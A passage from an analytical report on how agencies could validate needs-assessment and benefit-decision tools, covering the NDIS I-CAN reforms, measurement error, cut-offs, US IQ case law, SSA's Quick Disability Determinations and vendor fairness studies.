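Parliament changed the NDIS Act in 2024 to allow the new way of setting budgets. According to *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), an August consultation paper from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, adults will move to it gradually from April 2027, and the department expects to finish by December 2030. People will keep their current plans until new ones replace them. The government had planned to start in mid-2026 but postponed after a consultation that drew 1,518 responses, which the department's *NDIS Rules* (2026) summarises. Respondents complained that they could not comment usefully on an assessment and a budget method without seeing the details.

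An assessor from the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) will hold a guided conversation with the claimant, who can bring a relative or advocate. The core interview covers 54 areas in 12 domains, including mobility, self-care, communication, behaviour and physical health. For each area, the assessor rates how often the claimant needs support, from 0 (never) to 5 (continuously), and how much, from 0 (independent) to 5 (pervasive).

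Standard I-CAN adds the two ratings to give a score from 0 to 10. The Centre for Disability Studies' *Instrument for the Classification & Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN) Report* (2025), a sample published by the tool's developer, scores an invented man called John. For mobility, he scores 4 for transfers, 4 for carrying things, 0 for walking and, because staff drive him everywhere, 7 for transport. His average is 3.75. The report also displays the highest score in each domain, a sensible precaution against compensatory scoring, in which averaging hides a severe need.

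A separate questionnaire covers the claimant's circumstances, such as living arrangements, work, equipment and unpaid help from family. Some claimants will also need one or more of 23 targeted assessments, for example on epilepsy, home modifications or behaviour support. Most of these assessments draw on reports from health professionals.

### Recording the answers

To support the claim that assessors record answers correctly, the NDIA could have a second assessor rate recordings of real interviews and count how often the two ratings differ. It would also need to check that claimants, including those who use interpreters or communication aids, understood the questions. The claim fails if people hide their difficulties out of habit or embarrassment, if a relative answers for them, or if the assessor misunderstands what they describe.

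The new process has some protection against this. The assessor goes over the information with the claimant at the end, and the claimant receives the report and can point out errors. According to the NDIA's *Assessments and Budgeting co-design working group meeting December 2025* (2025), the first 80 assessors will be allied health professionals or have another relevant qualification, and must pass an accreditation process.

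The draft template for the report also prints the ratings, as some respondents had asked, which makes mistakes easier to spot. In the NDIA's *Your support needs assessment report*, another invented John becomes "withdrawn sometimes", but the frequency rating is "daily". The developer's sample describes nearly the same man, with the same rating, and explains that his mood fluctuates throughout the day. The NDIA's shorter wording leaves the reader unsure whether the sentence or the rating is wrong. This is only a template, but the agency should count such mismatches in real reports, because the budget depends on the ratings and claimants will mostly read the sentences.

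### Another assessor, another day

The best evidence of reliability here would come from having two assessors interview the same claimants separately, and from repeating interviews a few weeks later with claimants whose needs had not changed. Vivienne Riches and colleagues, who developed I-CAN, reported good agreement between raters in a 2009 study of an earlier version. In *I-CAN* (2014), Samuel Arnold, Riches and Roger Stancliffe found that version 4.2 had internal consistency between 0.73 and 0.91 in a sample of 186 people.

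Internal consistency is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it only measures how consistent the answers within a domain are in one interview. If John's brother plays down every problem, the answers will still be consistent, but a second interview without the brother could produce quite different scores.

The earlier results may not apply to the NDIS either. Its assessors are a new workforce using modified questions, and everyone present knows that money depends on the answers. In the research described in the previous section, assessors of work disability agreed with each other much less in insurance settings than in research settings.

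Even high reliability can leave large errors in individual budgets. If *s* is the standard deviation of a result across claimants and *r* is its reliability coefficient, then:

typical error = *s* × √(1 − *r*)

If the weekly hours of support calculated for different claimants have a standard deviation of 10, and the reliability coefficient is 0.90, which most researchers would call excellent, the typical error is about 3.2 hours a week. At a hypothetical price of A$70 an hour, that error is worth about A$11,500 a year. The NDIA should therefore publish the typical error in hours or dollars as well as the coefficient.

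A person's score may change between two days because their needs have changed, rather than because of an error. Members of the NDIA's working group asked whether the rating scale could reliably measure needs that come and go, as they often do in mental illness. If an interview asks about the past year, the same claimant should get similar scores on good and bad days, unless their answers are influenced by how they feel that day. Interviewing the same people on both kinds of day would show whether this happens.

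### Scores and real support needs

Arnold and his co-authors also compared a classification based on I-CAN scores with expert clinical judgement for 49 people. Agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.94 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). This is the most encouraging published result for I-CAN, though the sample was small. The strength of this evidence also depends on how much the experts knew about each person from sources other than the interview. If they relied on the same notes as the tool, their agreement can show that the tool interprets the notes sensibly, but not that the notes are accurate.

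Riches and colleagues had mixed success using I-CAN scores to explain how many hours of support people received. That finding is closer to how the NDIS intends to use the tool, but it is ambiguous. The scores may have missed some needs, or services may have allocated hours for reasons unrelated to need, such as how many staff a group home had on its roster.

I-CAN adds a rating for how often someone needs support to a rating for how much support they need, so very different needs can get the same score. In the developer's sample report, John gets 5 for eating, because he needs a minor reminder every day to slow down (3 + 2), and 5 for household maintenance, which other people occasionally do for him entirely (1 + 4). Someone who needs no help for most of the year but complete care during rare relapses could score 6 (1 + 5), the same as someone who needs moderate help every day (3 + 3). The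 time a support worker spends is closer to frequency multiplied by duration than to a sum, and going from "weekly" to "daily" adds one point but means seven times as many visits. The total may therefore be a fair guide to the intensity of support but a bad guide to hours. The NDIA's draft report keeps the two ratings separate, so its budget method could combine them differently.

*NDIS new framework planning*, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's summary of feedback from late 2025, records a concern that the interview's questions about daily support may miss the need for help with learning new skills. For example, a claimant who could learn to take the bus alone after three months of training might be assessed as permanently needing a driver.

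Most importantly, the published studies concern other versions of the tool. The developer, the Centre for Disability Studies, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the NDIS will use a customised version of I-CAN version 6, not version 6 itself. Small changes to the wording may not matter, but changes to the rating scale, the interviewers or the population could. The autism organisation Amaze (2026) told the department in March that nobody had yet tested the proposed tool for validity, accessibility or cultural safety with autistic people. To answer such objections, the NDIA would need results for each large group of claimants, since a good average could hide a group for whom the interview works badly.

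### From needs to a budget

A valid measure of need does not by itself justify a funding amount. The new budget has 18 categories of support, and *New framework planning*, a fact sheet from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, describes five main ways of working out the funding. A wrong rating would have different effects under each method.

| How the NDIA works out the amount | Examples | Likely effect of a wrong rating |
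|---|---|---|
| Estimated hours × price per hour | In-home support | Changes the budget in proportion |
| Relative level of need, matched to an amount | Therapy, support coordination | None within a level, but a jump between levels |
| Quote or benchmark price | Home modifications | Small, if the assessor recognises the need |
| Amount set by policy | Private transport | Matters if it changes eligibility or the funding level |
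| Single amount for everyone eligible | Specialised driver training | Matters only if it changes eligibility |

The amounts also depend on things other than disability. The department proposes to adjust for remoteness and to reduce in-home support where family or friends help, depending on how often they help and how long they can continue. If an assessor records that a 74-year-old mother can go on lifting her son indefinitely, the budget could be far too small even if every rating of the son is right.

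The consultation paper proposes a default amount for support in the community, instead of an amount chosen by an official. The fact sheet lists the same support under relative levels of need. These descriptions may be compatible if the default varies by level. If it doesn't, then even if the interview measured a claimant's need for company and outings perfectly, the result might not affect the funding for that support.

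Evidence for this part of the argument would have to show that people with similar needs get similar budgets and that the budgets are enough. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says that NDIA staff are using mock assessments to test both. It has promised details of the calculations later in 2026. It also promised drafts of the rules in its *New Framework Planning and NDIS Supports Consultation* (2026), which closed on 14 October.

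### Who could change the result

The NDIA's *a new way of planning* says that "real people" will always approve plans, and that the budget must be calculated from the assessment report using the method in the rules. The fact sheet confirms that staff must follow those rules. An NDIA official called a delegate reviews the report and the budget before approving the plan, but the official descriptions mention no general power to change a correctly calculated amount because it looks wrong for this person. The final rules could still include such a power. Without it, the scheme would resemble the earlier example of the top-floor flat, where nobody could change the total.

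A claimant who disputes the assessment can raise concerns with the delegate, who may arrange a replacement assessment. After approval, officials can vary part of a plan, for instance in a crisis or to make a small change, but they will use the same budget method to calculate the change. Claimants can also ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. Such a tribunal normally has the same powers as the official whose decision it reviews. Rules that bind the delegate would therefore ordinarily bind the tribunal too, so it could probably correct errors in how the budget method was applied but not replace the method, even if it was flawed.

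### Gold standard or unvalidated

The NDIA's *Developing a new support needs assessment* calls I-CAN "the gold standard of available, validated needs assessment tools". It cites more than 20 years of development, studies with a range of disability groups, and over four years' use of a customised version in a programme for older Australians. Long use shows that assessors can carry out the interview, but not that the resulting budgets were right.

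In the NDIA's *New tool to deliver simpler pathway to disability supports*, Mary-Ann O'Donovan, who heads the tool's developer, the Centre for Disability Studies, calls version 6 "the starting point" for the agency's new approach. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing goes further in its August consultation paper, which describes the new assessment as using an "independently validated methodology". Its *NDIS rules* (2026), published the same month, repeats that phrase two pages after reporting that the tool is still being tested and validated.

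In *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, a submission to a Senate inquiry into the government's 2026 NDIS bill, independent researcher Weisenberger (2026) argues that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed the planned tool. The Australian Federation of Disability Organisations, in its submission *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (Hall, 2026), also called for a delay, comprehensive pilots and independent evaluation before any full rollout. It added that the government itself concedes it lacks the data to assess some of the reforms. In a separate submission in February, the occupational therapy group OTSi (2026) had asked for an independent, published trial in which the assessment determined funding.

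The two sides are partly talking about different things. NDIA staff told the working group that I-CAN is "not a computer algorithm", which is true of the interview. But a budget method that follows fixed calculation steps is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, whether or not a computer carries it out. The studies from 2009 and 2014 support using I-CAN to describe and classify people's needs, so calling it simply unvalidated goes too far. However, they do not support using it to set NDIS budgets, and nobody could have validated the whole process by August 2026, because the department was still working out the calculations. OTSi's proposed trial would address this use.

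### Consequences

The reform could help claimants in some ways. They may have to pay for fewer expert reports, and most will be able to spend more of their budget as they choose. If the new method treats similar people alike, those who were bad at arguing their case should benefit.

Mistakes may also last longer. New plans can run for up to five years. Parliament passed the 2026 bill on 19 August, and the NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026) sets out the restrictions now in force on early reassessment. A claimant can ask for one after a significant and ongoing change in their functional capacity and support needs, or in their living, education, work or family support arrangements. The agency then has 90 days to decide whether to reassess. Someone whose assessor got their needs wrong, but whose circumstances haven't changed, must rely on a replacement assessment or a review.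 The original score needs better evidence behind it if errors last longer.

People will also adapt to the interview. The NDIA describes I-CAN as "strengths-based", so assessors encourage claimants to talk about what they can do. If claimants learn that every ability they mention lowers their budget, they will mention fewer, so answers may be accurate in a pilot but not after two years of real decisions. An agency can only find this out by repeating its checks once the answers affect people's budgets.

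### What to check the results against

All this evidence needs a criterion, which is an outcome or reference judgement the agency can check the tool against. Past budgets are the easiest criterion to get because the NDIA has so many. But the government justifies the reform by citing an independent review that found current planning inconsistent and inequitable, so a new method that closely matched past budgets would reproduce those problems.

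When a tool is tested against past decisions, random errors in those decisions can make a good tool look bad. If the decisions have a reliability of 0.45, the median for insurance settings in the previous section, even a perfect measure of need would correlate with them at only about 0.67 (the square root of 0.45). Systematic errors can have the opposite effect and make a bad tool look good. Suppose planners habitually gave too few hours to adults who lived with their mothers. A model trained on those plans would learn to treat living with a mother as a sign of lower need, and would score well when tested on other plans by the same planners.

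The average judgement of a panel of experts would be a better criterion if each expert examined every claimant independently and without seeing the tool's result. This is expensive, and it works only if the experts meet the claimant, because a panel that reads the tool's own report is largely checking the tool against itself.

Observing people at home would catch some things an interview misses. An occupational therapist might notice burns on the forearms of a man who says he cooks. But a visit lasts only a few hours, and many people make an effort for visitors. Emerge Australia's *Submission on NDIS Access Changes* (2026) warns that in chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), and often in long COVID, even minor exertion can cause a delayed and prolonged deterioration. Someone affected this way might make lunch while the therapist watches, then spend the next three days in bed. The submission is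 about who can join the scheme, but the same problem arises when setting budgets. Diaries or repeated contact over several weeks would be more informative than one visit.

Appeals are good for finding particular faults, because someone has examined the case closely and often has new evidence. But as with nH Predict, they cannot show how often the tool is wrong. In the NDIS, if the tribunal has to apply the agency's budget method, its decisions also cannot show that the method itself is unfair.

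The outcome closest to the scheme's purpose is whether people later have unmet needs. Researchers could count missed showers, falls, emergency requests for funding and relatives who give up caring. But these outcomes mostly reveal budgets that were too small, and they depend partly on whether there are support workers to hire. Unspent money is an especially poor measure because, as respondents to the department's consultation pointed out, people in remote areas may leave funds unspent when there are no services to buy.

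No single criterion is good enough, but the NDIA could combine them during the gradual rollout. If it chose at random who moves to the new system first, it could compare similar people under the old and new methods a year later. Independent researchers could measure unmet need and the strain on carers in both groups, and an expert panel could check whether a sample of budgets were too high or too low. The agency would need to be ready to restore funding quickly to anyone the new method had harmed.

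### A firmer criterion in breast screening

Breast screening shows what researchers can do with a better criterion. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the final results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet*. In one group, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

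The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93. The rate was about 12 per cent lower with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial met its aim of showing that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse. A tumour that appears within two years is strong evidence that screening either missed a cancer or took place too early to detect it. A pathologist can confirm the tumour without knowing the software's or the radiologists' findings.

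Even this criterion needs care. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, or 80.5 per cent and 73.8 per cent of each group's known cancers (those found at screening plus the interval cancers). But the AI group had 65 more known cancers in total, although random allocation should have made the two groups about equally likely to develop cancer. AI-supported reading probably found some cancers years earlier than usual, and perhaps some that would never have caused harm. Finding harmless cancers raises the percentage without helping anyone, so the count of interval cancers is the safer measure.

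No test can establish how many hours of help a person needs in the way a biopsy can confirm cancer, because the NDIS standard of "reasonable and necessary" support is partly a judgement about what a society owes its disabled members. The NDIA could still copy the design of the Swedish trial, which tested the whole procedure, including the radiologists and the rule for allocating them. An equivalent Australian study would test the interview, the calculation and the official's approval together.

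### Extra evidence for generative tools

I-CAN relies on a human interviewer, but an agency could use a language model to turn a recording of such an interview into ratings and a draft report. The agency would then have to defend the same five claims, but with two more sources of error. The model might give different ratings when it processes the same recording again, or when someone expresses the same facts in different words. These run and wording variances would be added to the denominator of the reliability formula from the previous section, which would lower the coefficient.

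Measuring run variance is simple but takes many repeats. If a model gives a claimant the same rating 20 times in a row, the true chance of a different rating could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a chance above 1 per cent takes about 300 identical results. An agency can't do this for every claimant, but it can do it for a varied sample of files. The sample should include extra cases close to the boundaries between funding levels, because a rating that varies between 2 and 3 matters most when the difference changes the budget.

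Developers can often make a model's output more repeatable by changing its settings, but this does not make the answer better supported. If the model sometimes gave a score of 2 and sometimes a 3, the new settings may just make it return one of those scores every time. Taking the median of several runs is usually better, provided the agency decides the number of runs in advance so that nobody can rerun the model until they like the result. With either method, wording can still affect the score.

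To test whether wording affects the ratings, the agency would rewrite a file without changing its facts and rate it again. "He needs prompting at every step of his shower" and "he showers himself with step-by-step prompts" describe the same support, but the second sounds more independent. A strengths-based interview will produce many sentences like the second. If the more positive wording lowers the ratings, the claimant's budget depends partly on how the assessor writes. The agency should also compare ratings based on an interpreter's English with ratings based on a native speaker's.

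A tool that rated everyone 3 would pass all these tests, so the agency also needs to change the facts and check that the ratings change accordingly. Changing "every day" to "once a week" should lower the frequency rating and leave the other ratings unchanged. Adding that the claimant's sister has moved abroad should change the record of family support but not the rating of how much help the claimant needs to wash. The agency would have to repeat these tests whenever the supplier updates the model, because an update could make the ratings less stable.

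## Error rates, cut-off points and differences between groups

An agency can count a tool's mistakes once it has a criterion it is willing to rely on. It should count wrongful denials and wrongful awards separately, because they harm different people. Sensitivity is the percentage of eligible claimants whom the tool marks as eligible, and specificity is the percentage of ineligible claimants whom it marks as ineligible.

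### Ten thousand claims

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, 35 per cent of them from eligible people, and always follows a tool whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent.

| | Eligible | Ineligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool marks as eligible | 3,150 | 650 | 3,800 |
| Tool marks as ineligible | 350 | 5,850 | 6,200 |

The agency makes 350 wrongful denials and 650 wrongful awards. A claimant who has been refused wants to know how likely the refusal is to be right. This is the negative predictive value, the percentage of refusals that are correct, here 5,850 out of 6,200, or 94 per cent. The positive predictive value is the percentage of awards that are correct, here 3,150 out of 3,800, or 83 per cent.

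Predictive values depend on the proportion of claimants who are eligible. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 were eligible, the same tool would mark 900 of them as eligible, along with 900 of the 9,000 ineligible claimants. Half the awards would be wrong, even though the tool's sensitivity and specificity had not changed. A supplier's claim that 83 per cent of a tool's awards are correct is therefore of little use to a new customer unless the customer's claimants are like those in the supplier's test.

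### Choosing the cut-off

Many tools produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be for an award. If the scores of eligible and ineligible claimants each follow a bell curve with the same spread, the tool in the example could give any of these results:

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Wrongful denials | Wrongful awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 96% | 700 | 260 |
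| Middle | 90% | 90% | 350 | 650 |
| Lenient | 95% | 82% | 175 | 1,170 |

The strict cut-off produces the fewest mistakes, 960 against 1,000 for the middle cut-off and 1,345 for the lenient one, but it denies one eligible claimant in five. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrongful denial does *k* times as much harm as a wrongful award, the total harm is *k* times the number of wrongful denials, plus the number of wrongful awards. The middle cut-off then does less harm than the strict one when *k* is above about 1.1, and the lenient cut-off does the least harm of the three when *k* is above about 3.

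The same reasoning applies to a single claimant. Suppose a wrongful denial does *k* times as much harm as a wrongful award. If the probability that the claimant is eligible is *p*, the expected harm of refusing is *k* × *p* and the expected harm of awarding is 1 − *p*. Awarding does less harm whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*), so if a wrongful denial is three times as harmful as a wrongful award, the agency should award at any probability above 25 per cent. A legal standard of "more likely than not" sets the threshold at 50 per cent, which treats the two mistakes as equally harmful. An agency bound by that standard cannot lower it, but it can look harder for evidence before it refuses a claim.

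Statistics alone cannot determine *k*, because the harm a mistake causes depends on the decision. Someone wrongly refused a disability pension may lose their home, while an employee wrongly refused a special keyboard can often ask again next month. Agencies also detect some kinds of mistake more easily than others. US law requires federal reviewers to check at least half of the disability awards that state agencies make to adults, but sets no matching quota for refusals. In fiscal 2023 the Social Security Administration spent $68 million checking 323,000 awards, of which about 5,500 were reversed. Officials who see thousands of wrongful awards every year, and learn of wrongful denials mainly when claimants appeal, may come to favour a stricter cut-off without deciding that wrongful denials matter less.

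### Scores close to the line

Using a cut-off means treating the score as exact, but scores have the typical error described in the previous section, which psychologists call the standard error of measurement (SEM). For an IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.90, the SEM is 15 × √(1 − 0.90), or about 4.7 points. In the theory behind this formula, a person's "true" score is the average they would get over many independent attempts. About 68 per cent of their actual scores would fall within one SEM of that average, and about 95 per cent within two.

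Suppose a scheme requires an IQ of 70 or below, and a claimant's true score is 68. On this test, they have about one chance in three of scoring above 70 and losing a benefit they qualify for. Moving the cut-off to 75 would protect them but would also admit people whose true scores are well above 70, and people who scored just above 75 could still say that measurement error had excluded them.

The US Supreme Court has dealt with this problem in death penalty cases. In 2002 it held in *Atkins v. Virginia* that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability, and left the states to define the condition. The usual definition requires low intellectual functioning, poor adaptive functioning (how someone copes with everyday tasks such as communication and self-care) and onset in childhood. Florida stopped the inquiry if a prisoner's IQ score was above 70, as the Congressional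 Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains. Freddie Hall had seven admissible scores between 71 and 80, so the Florida courts rejected his claim of intellectual disability.

In *Hall v. Florida* (2014) the Supreme Court rejected this rule because "intellectual disability is a condition, not a number." Florida had treated the score as conclusive when experts would look at other evidence, and had ignored the imprecision that the test's designers acknowledge. A prisoner whose score is 75 or below must be allowed to present evidence of adaptive functioning. The Court also noted that several similar scores are not conclusive, because a flawed test, or a consistent flaw in how people administer it, can repeatedly produce the same wrong result.

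Under *Hall*, states may use a cut-off of 70 if they allow for the measurement error around it. In effect, a score within that margin cannot decide the case alone, and somebody has to look at how the person lives. Neither *Hall* nor *Atkins* binds benefit agencies, but an agency could treat any points threshold the same way, because its scores also contain measurement error.

### Five scores for one man

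A claimant often has several scores, so the agency needs a rule for combining them. Joseph Smith, whom Alabama sentenced to death for a 1997 murder, scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests. A federal district court called it a close case, considered his school records and everyday functioning, and found that he was intellectually disabled. An appeals court agreed. In 2025 the Supreme Court took the case to decide whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several scores.

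On 21 May 2026 the Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) without answering the question. It dismissed the case as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have taken it. The lower courts' decision setting aside Smith's death sentence therefore stands.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, supported the dismissal because nobody had developed the question in the lower courts. The expert witnesses had each used their judgement to read all five scores alongside the other evidence, and none had combined the scores by formula. Justice Alito wanted to give courts guidance, and three colleagues joined most of his dissent. He considered it acceptable to use a composite score, the median, or an expert's view of where the scores cluster. He called it "flagrantly unsound" to take the bottom of the error range around the lowest score. For Smith, the bottom of that range was 69.

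Alito is right about that method. Suppose someone's true IQ is 75, each test has an SEM of 3, and a court subtracts one SEM from the lowest score. The chance of a result of 70 or below is about 25 per cent with one test and about 77 per cent with five independent tests, so a person could eventually qualify just by taking more tests. Using only the highest score, one of the options Alabama suggested, would make a person less likely to qualify with each extra test. Sotomayor replied that the appeals court had expressly rejected the lowest-score rule and had relied on the evidence as a whole.

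The more rigorous methods still leave room for argument. Smith's median is 74 and his average is 74.6, but a composite would be lower than either. Scoring as low as about 75 on five different tests is rarer than doing so on one, so a person with those scores ranks lower in the population than the average suggests. How much lower depends on how strongly the tests correlate across the population. If each test has an SEM of 3 and any two of them correlate at 0.85, Smith's composite is about 72.9, with a 95 per cent range of 70.1 to 75.7. If they correlate at 0.80, the range is 69.4 to 75.2. Under Alito's approach, a court could reject Smith's claim on the composite alone if the correlation were 0.85, but not if it were 0.80.

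An agency that combines scores should choose its method before anyone sees the results. It should also check whether a reasonable change in the assumptions would reverse the decision, because if it would, the scores are not enough to decide the claim.

### Tools that can approve but not refuse

Some organisations avoid part of this problem by allowing the tool to approve claims or speed them up, but never to refuse them. Every claim the tool does not select goes to a person.

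In the example of 10,000 claims, suppose the agency automatically approves the 3,800 that the tool marks as eligible and sends the other 6,200 to assessors. If the assessors also have a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, they approve 315 of the 350 eligible people whom the tool missed, so wrongful denials fall to 35. But the tool's 650 wrongful awards remain, and the assessors add another 585. In practice, wrongful denials would fall by less, because a file with little evidence can lead the tool and an assessor to make the same mistake.

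The Social Security Administration (SSA) uses its Quick Disability Determinations model more cautiously, only to change the order of the queue. An experienced examiner receives each flagged case within a working day and applies the usual standards. According to SSA's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*, a strong claim must also have readily available medical evidence.

The best public accuracy figure is an old one, from the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *National Rollout of Quick Disability Determinations* (2009), which examined 575 flagged claims from 2008 and found that examiners had allowed 537 (93 per cent). Of the 38 claimants who were denied, 15 could still do their past work or other work, and eight had impairments that examiners did not expect to last twelve months. The auditors thought the model had reasonably flagged all 38, given what the claimants had first told the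 agency.

That 93 per cent is a positive predictive value. The examiners knew which claims the model had flagged, so their agreement is not a fully independent check. Death rates provide some outside support. Koudou and Dely (2022), in *Quick Disability Determination Cases*, followed adults who applied in fiscal 2015 and eventually received an award. Within a year of applying, 32 per cent of those with flagged cases had died, compared with 4.5 per cent of the others.

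The audit sampled only flagged claims, so it cannot show the model's sensitivity, but a rough estimate is possible. Koudou and Dely report that the model flagged 7.1 per cent of cases in fiscal 2020. If 93 per cent of those were eligible, and 35 per cent of all claimants were eligible as in the invented example, the model found about 19 per cent of the eligible people. That may be acceptable for moving urgent cases to the front of the queue. An agency that used the same flag to decide who gets benefits would refuse about four in five eligible claimants.

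### Those the model does not select

Deciding flagged cases first makes other claimants wait longer. In fiscal 2020, flagged cases took an average of 27 days and the others 113. If the model only reordered the queue, and every case took the same amount of work, everyone would have waited about 107 days without it. On those assumptions, unflagged claimants waited about six days longer because of the model, while flagged claimants waited about 80 days less. Flagged cases probably take less work than average, which would make the delay for the others even smaller. That delay is reasonable given how many flagged claimants die within the year.

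Staffing has mattered far more to everyone else. NOSSCR's *SSA's OIG Releases Report on Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times* (2025) summarises an audit that found average processing time rose from 121 days in fiscal 2019 to 219 in fiscal 2023, as state agencies lost experienced examiners. Gore's *Social Security Cuts Backlog of Disability Claims by 30%* reports that waits have since shortened, with initial claims taking almost 45 days less than a year earlier.

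Examiners may also view unflagged claims with suspicion. On the figures above, about 31 per cent of unflagged claimants would be eligible, against 35 per cent of all claimants, so the lack of a flag is very weak evidence against a claimant. An examiner who thinks of the model as a detector of genuine claims could easily give the lack of a flag too much weight. No published study appears to have tested whether examiners do this. SSA could find out by giving examiners matched files, some with a note that the model had not flagged the claim.

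The model may also miss some kinds of claimant more often than others. Cancers, kidney failure and very premature birth dominated the awards in the 2009 audit. Multiple sclerosis, depression and chronic pain were not among the 15 most common diagnoses. The model scores only what staff enter electronically at the initial application, so a claimant who describes a serious illness unclearly may get a low score.

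For several years the flag also depended on where people lived. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Selection Process for Quick Disability Determinations* (2012) explains that SSA used to set a separate cut-off for each state office to even out their workloads. In May 2010, 3,692 claims went into the ordinary queue although they scored at least as high as claims that other offices fast-tracked. SSA moved to national cut-offs in December 2011, one for each main type of claim. The old cut-offs did not take into account how much harm a delay would do to the claimant.

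### What an average can hide

Suppose 70 of the 3,500 eligible people in the invented example have a rare condition, and the tool's sensitivity for them is only 60 per cent. It wrongly refuses 28 of them, compared with seven at a sensitivity of 90 per cent. If its sensitivity for the other eligible people is 90.6 per cent, its overall sensitivity is still 90 per cent. Readers could not tell from that overall figure that two in five people with the condition are refused a benefit they qualify for.

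To find such a group, an agency has to calculate error rates for it separately and choose which rates to compare. Equal award rates are a poor target if one group is eligible more often. Equal sensitivity and specificity are better targets, but the share of awards that are correct can still differ between groups. In the earlier figures, with a tool that has 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity, 83 per cent of awards are correct in a group where 35 per cent of people are eligible, but only 50 per cent are correct in a group where 10 per cent are eligible. When eligibility rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot equalise all of these measures. For disability decisions, sensitivity should usually take priority because it is the chance that an eligible person gets what they are owed.

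### The Anterior study

Anterior sells software for prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. Its tool either recommends approval or passes the case to a person. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026), written by three of the company's staff, compares the tool's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 real cases. It looks for differences by sex, age, race and income (using type of insurance as a stand-in for income), but not by disability.

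The tool disagreed with the nurses in about 6 per cent of cases. The rate was 5.8 per cent for women and 6.3 per cent for men. It was also 5.8 per cent for adults up to 50 and 6.3 per cent for those over 50. The rates for patients with lower-income and higher-income types of insurance differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers had only 920 usable cases for the comparison by race, and they rightly call that result inconclusive.

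The researchers decided in advance to accept a gap of up to five percentage points. That limit is generous when the average error rate is 6 per cent, because one group could have nearly twice the error rate of another and still pass. The findings for sex and age would also hold under a stricter limit, since the data rule out gaps of more than about two points. For race, the range of plausible gaps extends beyond five points once the researchers adjust for the medical guideline and for age.

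A bigger weakness is that the study combines two kinds of mistake in one error rate: approving a request that a nurse would have sent for further review, and sending for review a request that a nurse would have approved. The insurer bears most of the cost of a mistaken approval, while an unnecessary review delays the patient. Two groups could each have an error rate of 6 per cent even if one mostly got mistaken approvals and the other mostly got unnecessary reviews. Reporting the rate of each kind of mistake for each group would show whether this happens.

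The study is useful evidence about sex and age, and it reports its uncertainty more openly than many vendors' reports do. It does not show whether the tool works as well for a wheelchair user or a person with an intellectual disability, whose requests may be unusual and whose files may be long. The income comparison also left out everyone on Medicare, which covers most long-term SSDI recipients.

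### Evidence from outside the vendors

The criterion problem from the previous section can also hide unequal treatment of groups. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues describe a clear case in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). US health systems chose patients for extra care using software that predicted their medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Similarly, if nurses tend to be too strict with disabled patients' requests, a tool that agrees with the nurses equally often for each group will reproduce that strictness.

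There is less independent evidence on disability itself. The clearest example from a support scheme came out of a lawsuit in Arkansas, which in 2016 began using an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Colin Lecher describes the case in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018). The algorithm was a fixed set of rules, and an ordinary coding mistake made it handle cerebral palsy incorrectly. This produced wrong results for hundreds of people with that diagnosis, mostly reducing their hours. The state's lawyers and officials defended the system until the claimants' lawyer worked through the calculations.

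In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), Kate Glazko and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare a real CV with versions that added a disability-related award, scholarship, panel talk and membership. These additions should have helped, but GPT-4 ranked the improved CV higher in only 15 of 60 comparisons. With instructions to avoid bias against disabled people, it ranked the improved CV higher in 37, though the gains were much smaller for some disabilities than for others. GPT-4 is several generations old, and choosing job applicants is a different task from deciding on support or coverage. An insurer could still use the method by adding an unrelated disability to a set of real requests and counting how many the tool stops approving.

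## When human review of a tool's output is real

Organisations usually respond to worries about a tool's mistakes by promising that a person checks every result. Suppose software recommends refusing benefits to the warehouse worker with multiple sclerosis, and an official signs the letter. The signature alone is very weak evidence of how much checking the official did.

An official who signs off on a tool's recommendation may have given only formal approval, confirming that the form is complete and the right software ran, without checking whether the claimant can stand for six hours. In an informed review, the official reads the recommendation together with the evidence behind it and asks whether it is right. In independent judgement, the official works out an answer from the evidence before comparing it with the software's. Formal approval gives the claimant a named person to complain to,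 but it cannot correct a mistake about the claimant. Officials who approve NDIS budgets may be able to give little more than formal approval if the final rules bind them to the calculated amount.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer has to see the record itself. If the same software wrote both the summary and the recommendation, a fact missing from one will probably be missing from the other, and the two will look reassuringly consistent.

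A reviewer who reads at the pace of the family doctors in Shemtob and colleagues' study can get through the notes of about fourteen appointments in ten minutes per claim, but a long-standing patient's record may cover two hundred appointments.

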